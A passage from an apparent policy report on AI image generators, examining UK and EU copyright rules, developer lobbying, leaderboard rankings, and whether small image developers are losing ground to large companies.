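The UK government received 11,520 responses by February 2025, 10,110 through its online form and 1,410 by email. It said that most came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and that many repeated or built on template letters. Among people who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted licences to be required in all cases and 3 per cent backed the government's plan, according to a December 2025 progress statement.

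These percentages show that copyright owners could organise thousands of people, but they don't measure public opinion, because people chose whether to reply and campaigners supplied much of the wording. Newspapers ran a joint front-page campaign, more than 1,000 musicians released an album of silent studio recordings, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted for transparency amendments. The government then promised Parliament the report and economic assessment it published in March 2026.

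The large developers didn't defend the plan. OpenAI said it preferred a broad exception with no opt-out. Some people in AI and research told the government that the opt-out would be stricter than the rules elsewhere, so it wouldn't attract developers to Britain. By March 2026 the government had dropped its preference for the plan, citing strong opposition and a lack of evidence about how copyright affects AI development.

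The creative industries stopped the exception, but they didn't get the licensing duty they had asked for, or a law requiring developers to disclose their training data. The government said it would work on best practice for disclosure and keep collecting evidence.

Britain therefore kept a law that its own officials consider hard on small AI firms, although no large developer had asked for it to do so. A copyright rule can favour large developers even when they lobby against it.

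### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' opt-outs. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Independent experts wrote it over about ten months with comments from more than 1,000 participants, among them model developers, small firms, academics and copyright owners. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the largest technology firms privileged access.

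Developers that sign the copyright chapter promise to:

- keep a written copyright policy and put someone in charge of it;
- crawl only works they can lawfully access, without breaking paywalls, and avoid sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent pirates;
- obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs;
- take reasonable steps to stop their models from producing infringing output;
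- give copyright owners a contact point for complaints.

An earlier draft also asked developers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether datasets collected by others had respected opt-outs. The final version left this out. That probably helped small developers, which often train on public lists such as LAION-5B because they can't afford to crawl the web themselves. It also helped any large firm that trains on such lists.

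Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Bria, which already licenses its pictures, was on the first list of signatories in August 2025, while Midjourney, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs were not. Around 40 organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and other copyright owners called the outcome a betrayal of the AI Act's aims. Copyright owners had less influence here than in Britain.

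The chapter makes few specific allowances for small firms. Its measures are meant to be proportionate to a developer's size, but every signatory makes the same promises. The European Commission's separate template for the public summary that developers must write about their training data is a little more specific. Most developers must list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content, but small and medium-sized firms need to list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

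The Commission's definition of a general-purpose model may matter more to the smallest developers. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model that makes pictures from text normally counts only if its training used more than 10²³ calculations. The small model in *Know, then Draw* took about 6,600 hours on chips that can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so its training run used at most:

6,600 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²²

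That is less than a quarter of the threshold, so a start-up with a similar model would probably need neither the copyright policy nor the summary. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model is also usually exempt, unless the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. These exemptions apply only to the AI Act, so both kinds of firm must still respect opt-outs under EU copyright law.

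### Who speaks for small developers

a16z is probably the best-funded voice for AI start-ups. It led the first large investment in Black Forest Labs, so it has a direct interest in at least one small image developer. But it also owns shares in OpenAI. Both companies gain from free training, so its lobbying on that subject suits them both. It has less reason to press for rules that would help Black Forest Labs at OpenAI's expense, such as a ban on exclusive data deals.

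Open-source groups have similar ties. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, has argued in several countries for rules that small and non-profit developers can follow, and its shareholders include Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Engine represents start-ups more directly, but most of its members build products on AI models or other technology rather than train image generators. Such start-ups mainly want cheap access to a good model, whoever trained it.

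Small developers also disagree among themselves. The table lists what different firms would probably gain or lose from four rules, based on how they make their money.

| Rule | Large developers | Small developers that train on web pictures | Small developers that buy licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free training on public web pictures | Gain | Gain | Lose, because rivals can undercut them |
| Lighter duties for small firms | No gain | Gain | Gain |
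| Ban on exclusive data deals | Lose | Gain | Gain |
| Right to buy access to platforms' user pictures | Lose, if they own a platform | Gain | Gain |

The companies with the most lobbyists support only the first of these rules. The other three would benefit both kinds of small developer, but no well-funded group has made them its priority. Fairly Trained comes closest to representing developers that pay, though its founder, Newton-Rex, campaigns mostly for creators.

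### Testing the capture claim

These records give little support to the simplest form of the claim that large developers want licensing laws in order to shut out rivals. Google, Meta, OpenAI and a16z have all asked governments for the right to train without licences. They opposed Britain's opt-out plan or showed no interest in it, and Meta refused to sign even the EU's fairly mild code. Stability AI and Midjourney also rely on fair use, so on the main question the large developers are asking for what most small ones want. Companies don't always tell governments what they really want, but it would be odd for them to put this much effort into fighting a rule they secretly welcomed.

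Lobbying records are less useful for testing Lemley and Noti-Victor's version of the claim, in which large developers weaken everyone else's fair use defence by signing licences, because companies don't report licences as lobbying. They can still use them politically. When OpenAI argued against the disclosure rule in California, its lawyer cited the company's contract with the Associated Press as evidence that developers and copyright owners were already working together. Most small developers have no such contract.

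The White House's suggestion on collective bargaining may matter most. If Congress let copyright owners negotiate as a group, the largest owners would probably settle terms with the largest developers first. A small developer might benefit from a standard licence it could buy without a year of negotiations. But it might also have to accept a price that Google and OpenAI had agreed to, unless Congress required the group to offer smaller firms lower rates or let them pay a share of revenue.

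## Is image generation concentrating, and is copyright the cause?

Large companies have overtaken most of the specialists in image generation since 2024. Some economists and lawyers who study AI markets would have expected this whatever happened to copyright. They think a developer's survival depends on computing power, deals with cloud companies, distribution through products people already use, and feedback from users, and that copyright is at most a minor cause of the shift.

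### Computing, partners and customers

The main barrier to entering the AI market is the fixed cost of training, according to *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. It gives the example of a computing system that Meta was reportedly building with 350,000 Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost more than $10 billion.

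Many start-ups make deals with companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The start-up gets computing power and a way to reach customers, and the large company gets access to the start-up's latest models, which often compete with its own. Bruegel sees no easy remedy, because start-ups need these deals and governments could not afford to build computing systems as large as those companies have.

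Bruegel was thinking mainly of the largest language models, and an image model can cost far less. The final training run for the model in *Know, then Draw* cost roughly $20,000. But some of the best image generators now belong to the same families as large language models. Google's Nano Banana Pro, for example, is also called Gemini 3 Pro Image. An image specialist without a language model of that quality may struggle to match it.

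Google can also add a new generator to services that already have many users, and it put its image model in services that reach more than 2 billion people a month, according to *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) reports that the Gemini app had 450 million monthly users in July 2025 and 650 million in October, after the first Nano Banana came out in August. The generator probably doesn't explain all of that growth. Microsoft has built its own image model into OneDrive, its file storage service, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*.

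Midjourney has to persuade each customer to sign up and pay. Even if its revenue is $500 million a year and every customer is on the cheapest plan, at $10 a month, it has only about 4 million subscribers.

Feedback from users is a less certain advantage. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, use a mathematical model with an established developer, a newcomer and a firm that builds an application on one of their models. The firm becomes less willing to switch as it learns how the established developer's model behaves, so that developer may charge a low fee at first to win customers. A large company can more easily afford this. But the strategy works less well if the firm can apply what it has learned to another model.

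Professional image makers seem able to switch between image generators. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes tests in which 13 production professionals compared leading generators. Such professionals increasingly use several models, for example one for quick ideas, another for controlled editing and a third for finishing. The tests come from Everypixel, which runs its own image service, and the group was small. If these professionals are typical, though, user experience does little to protect any one developer.

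### Where these authors disagree

Bruegel thinks strict copyright enforcement would raise the price of training data and might push small developers out of the market, so it wants the EU to abolish the opt-out. It also expects the world's supply of pictures and sound to last for another two decades of training. On that view, small image developers would run short of pictures because of the law or the price, not because too few exist.

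*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, rejects both of Bruegel's barriers. It argues that newcomers can raise money from investors, scrape or buy data, and build on free datasets and models, and that a better algorithm or a more pleasant product matters more than a large store of data. One of its examples is that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion "thrive in image generation". That was a reasonable description of Midjourney, but Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, had needed a rescue by new investors in 2024.

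In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, defends the deals between AI developers and large companies that worry competition authorities. He finds that developers usually have deals with several large companies at once, which makes it harder for any one of those companies to shut out rivals. He thinks the deals help newcomers by lowering the cost of entry. He also notes that leading firms in digital markets can fall quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared.

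Bruegel and Barnett both see benefits in the deals, but they draw opposite conclusions about copyright. Barnett thinks the more likely market failure is that AI developers infringe copyright on a large scale without paying, and he wants stronger enforcement. He expects licensing to develop once copyright owners can rely on their rights, as it has in other content markets. He doesn't say what a small image developer would do in the meantime.

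According to Bruegel's summary of their reports, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is concerned that a few large companies supply the computing, expertise and routes to revenue, while the French competition authority worries that parts of the EU's AI Act might weigh more heavily on start-ups. The French authority recommends collective licensing, with prices that reflect the data's value. *AI, competition, and regulation* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy Oxera, lists cloud computing, proprietary data and large firms' control of the products that use AI as its main concerns. It takes no position on whether to intervene.

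### Who leads the quality rankings

Two websites, Artificial Analysis and Arena, rank image generators by public vote. Voters compare two pictures without being told which model made each, and the sites turn the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. The table shows the highest-ranked model from each of the top ten developers in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranked 165 models on 29 September 2026.

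| Developer | Place of best model | Score | Price per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1,195 | $210.70 |
| SpaceXAI (maker of Grok) | 4 | 1,153 | $60 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 1,148 | $38.90 |
| Google | 6 | 1,124 | $67 |
| Meta | 7 | 1,112 | $10 |
| Alibaba | 14 | 1,088 | $40 |
| ByteDance | 15 | 1,079 | $90 |
| Black Forest Labs | 22 | 1,027 | $60 |
| Krea | 24 | 1,026 | $60 |
| Recraft | 27 | 1,021 | $35 |

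Seven large companies hold the first 21 places. If the scores work as chess ratings do, voters would prefer OpenAI's best model to Black Forest Labs' best about 72 per cent of the time. Small developers also face heavy pressure on price, which makes it harder to compensate for lower quality by charging less. Meta's model scores higher than Black Forest Labs' best and costs a sixth as much.

The specialists used to do much better. When Artificial Analysis launched its leaderboard in 2024, Midjourney v6 beat more than a dozen other models, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. The same version was 115th in September 2026. On 12 January 2026, Black Forest Labs still held fourth, sixth and seventh places in LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2026). By 29 November the site, now called Arena, had only one small developer in its top 15 for artistic pictures, Reve, which was 10th and 15th (Arena,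 2026). The January ranking was not limited to artistic pictures, so the two lists are not strictly comparable.

Microsoft shows how quickly a rich company can catch up, even without a noticeable change in copyright law in its favour. It released its first image model in November 2025, and a later version took second place on Arena in August 2026, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

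These rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to new models. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis gave the Chinese developer HiDream's newest model the same score as OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. By the end of September, HiDream's model was 85 points behind, although neither model was new. More votes or a different scoring method could explain the change.

The rankings probably underrate Midjourney too. It does not sell the automated access that testers normally use, and the newest version on Artificial Analysis' list dates from April 2025, although Midjourney has since released version 8. People may also pay for the look of Midjourney's pictures, which votes on single images may not capture.

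### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Chinese companies have advanced further in open-weight models than at the top of the market. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 ranked first among open-weight image models on Artificial Analysis in September and on Arena in November. A third site, Design Arena, ranked another Chinese model sixth, behind several from OpenAI (EconoTimes, *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings*, 2026).

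However, two small developers were close behind Alibaba among open-weight models in September. The Canadian company Ideogram had the next two models, and Black Forest Labs had the one after that. Alibaba's wider following may be the bigger threat to them. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from the Qwen family, though most models in that family are language models.

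Small firms also do well among cheap models. Arena lists the models that no other model outscores at the same price or less. Three of the nine listed in November came from small firms (Krea, Recraft and Pruna AI), and each cost about one cent a picture. Meta's higher-scoring model cost about the same, so this advantage may not last.

### Why nobody can calculate a reliable concentration index

Rankings of image generators do not measure market share. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) has the best usage figure, reporting that people create 4 billion pictures a week with the company's products. Midjourney told the court in the studios' case that its users had made more than one billion in total. OpenAI's users now make that many in less than two days, although Midjourney's figure is a minimum and more than a year old. OpenAI's share cannot be calculated without comparable counts for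 Google, Meta and Adobe.

Some market shares have been published for chatbots, which now make many of the world's AI pictures. In the Mercatus Center's figures for January 2025, ChatGPT has 59.5 per cent, Microsoft's Copilot 14.3 per cent and Google's Gemini 13.5 per cent. These shares put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index between about 3,930 and 4,090, depending on how the rest of the market divides. But Copilot ran on OpenAI's models at the time, and counting it with ChatGPT raises the index to at least about 5,630.

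Those figures are a poor substitute for shares of image generation. They leave out Midjourney and the other specialists, count people who never make a picture, and date from before Gemini's rapid growth. Midjourney's share would be larger measured by revenue than by number of pictures, because many people use ChatGPT for free.

Even a reliable concentration index might not show what has happened to small developers. Suppose Midjourney once had 40 per cent of the market, OpenAI 30, Stability AI 20 and Adobe 10, which gives an index of 3,000. Later OpenAI and Google have 25 each, Microsoft and Meta 15 each, and SpaceXAI and Midjourney 10 each. The index falls to 1,900, which indicates a less concentrated market, but the small developers' share has dropped from 60 per cent to 10. The quality rankings look more like this hypothetical market than like one that a single company is taking over.

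### Eleven small developers

The next table covers eleven specialists. Most of the funding figures come from company announcements or press reports at the time, and some are more than two years old. The "sued" column covers only the main suits against image and video generators, so a company marked "no" may still have faced a smaller claim. The last two columns come from Artificial Analysis' September ranking.

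| Developer | Finances | Sued | Status | Best place | Newest ranked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Revenue of $200 million to $500 million a year, no outside investors | Yes | Independent | 112 | April 2025 |
| MiniMax | Raised about $600 million in January 2026 | Yes | Listed in Hong Kong | 124 | February 2025 |
| Stability AI | Worth about $1 billion in 2022 | Yes | Rescued by investors in 2024 | 130 | October 2024 |
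| Runway | Raised $308 million in April 2025 | Yes | Active, mainly in video | 144 | November 2024 |
| Black Forest Labs | Raised $300 million in December 2025 | No | Active | 22 | January 2026 |
| Krea | Had raised $83 million by April 2025 | No | Active | 24 | June 2026 |
| Recraft | Raised $30 million in May 2025 | No | Active | 27 | September 2026 |
| Ideogram | Raised $80 million in February 2024 | No | Active | 35 | June 2026 |
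| Leonardo | Raised $31 million in December 2023 | No | Bought by Canva in July 2024 | 94 | August 2025 |
| Bria | Raised $40 million in March 2025 | No | Active | 111 | November 2025 |
| Playground | Unknown | No | Unclear | 139 | September 2024 |

Leonardo is the only one of the eleven known to have been bought. Its buyer, the design software company Canva, presented the purchase as a way to improve its own AI tools and did not give copyright as a reason. Leonardo has kept releasing models since. Playground has had no new model in the ranking since September 2024 and seems to have stopped competing at the top of the market, but it has not named copyright as the cause.

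Stability AI came closest to failing. The Information reported that the company took in less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million in the first quarter of 2024, and that it owed close to $100 million to cloud providers and other suppliers. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024, and new investors put money into the company in June.

Getty and the illustrators had been suing Stability AI for more than a year by then, so legal bills added to its losses, but they can hardly have been the main cause. Getty describes spending millions of dollars on a single case, which is small compared with Stability AI's debts. The lawsuits may have done more harm by deterring possible buyers, and that harm would not show up in the accounts.

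Some of the researchers who created Stable Diffusion left Stability AI and founded Black Forest Labs in 2024. The new company has not disclosed what it trained its first models on, and it is not a party to the main copyright lawsuits. Within two years it had a better model than Stability AI and had raised far more money. Lawsuits may have held Stability AI back, but it is equally possible that it fell behind because it lost the people who knew how to make good image generators and had spent too much on computing.

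### Did the developers that were sued do worse?

The best models from the four developers that copyright owners sued ranked 112th, 124th, 130th and 144th, while only one of the other seven developers, Playground, had its best model below 111th. If lawsuits had nothing to do with quality, the four would rank this low only about 2 per cent of the time.

However, copyright owners did not choose whom to sue at random. Illustrators and Getty sued Stability AI and Midjourney in early 2023, when those companies were among the best known, and their older models have since fallen behind. Runway concentrates on video, which the ranking does not measure. MiniMax had a newer image model that ranked 25th on Arena in November. If that model had come first among the eleven developers' best models, the 2 per cent would rise to 21 per cent, so the comparison depends heavily on one company.

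The companies that were sued look financially stronger. Midjourney has the highest known revenue of the eleven, and MiniMax and Runway each raised more than Black Forest Labs did in its December 2025 round. This also proves little, because copyright owners have a reason to sue companies with money.

Only one of the eleven companies has been sold, and copyright owners had not sued it. If lawsuits doubled the risk that a small developer would close or be sold within a few years, from 20 per cent to 40 per cent, there would still be a 13 per cent chance that all four sued companies survived independently. Their survival therefore doesn't rule out serious harm. The table also leaves out start-ups that never launched because investors were worried about copyright.

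Black Forest Labs is a better test of whether lawsuits are pushing small developers down the rankings, because it was not a defendant in any of the main suits. It ranked fourth on one site in January and 22nd on another in September. The change of site accounts for some of the drop, but much of the rest is due to new models from large companies. Lawsuits against small developers can't explain why Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI released better models.

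Copyright may still lead business customers to prefer large suppliers, for the same reason that websites dropped small vendors when the GDPR took effect. The evidence for this is thin. According to survey figures in the UK government's impact assessment, about 1 per cent of British businesses reported that the legal risks of copyright were preventing or delaying their adoption of AI. The survey did not cover whether copyright affected their choice of supplier.

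According to the impact assessment, British companies developed about 11 per cent of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3 per cent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The UK government thinks copyright law is probably one barrier to training the most advanced models in Britain, but says a lack of computing power and the cost of energy may also explain the fall. The figures cover all kinds of AI, and Britain's data mining rules restricted commercial training just as much for most of the period.

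### What developers spend on data

The UK government estimates that worldwide sales of AI training datasets were £2.2 billion in 2024. That is about 1 per cent of the £197 billion invested in AI that year, and it is the best evidence that copyright is a minor cost.

That figure covers only the data that developers chose to buy. If those purchases were just a tenth of the works that a compulsory rule would cover, licensing all of them at the same average price would cost £22 billion, or 11 per cent of investment. The tenth is an invented figure, because nobody knows the true proportion. The UK government accepts that if developers had to license everything, they might pass the higher cost on to their customers.

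Prices might also change. The UK government expects a licensing duty to strengthen owners' bargaining position, particularly for works that are hard to replace. Among pictures, this probably applies more to film characters and news photographs than to everyday scenes.

The 1 per cent is also an average for the whole industry, and much of the £197 billion came from companies far larger than any image start-up. At Freepik's prices, a licence for two billion pictures would cost $40 million to $80 million. That is 13 to 27 per cent of the $300 million Black Forest Labs raised in December 2025, 48 to 96 per cent of the $83 million Krea had raised by April 2025, and more than Recraft's $30 million.
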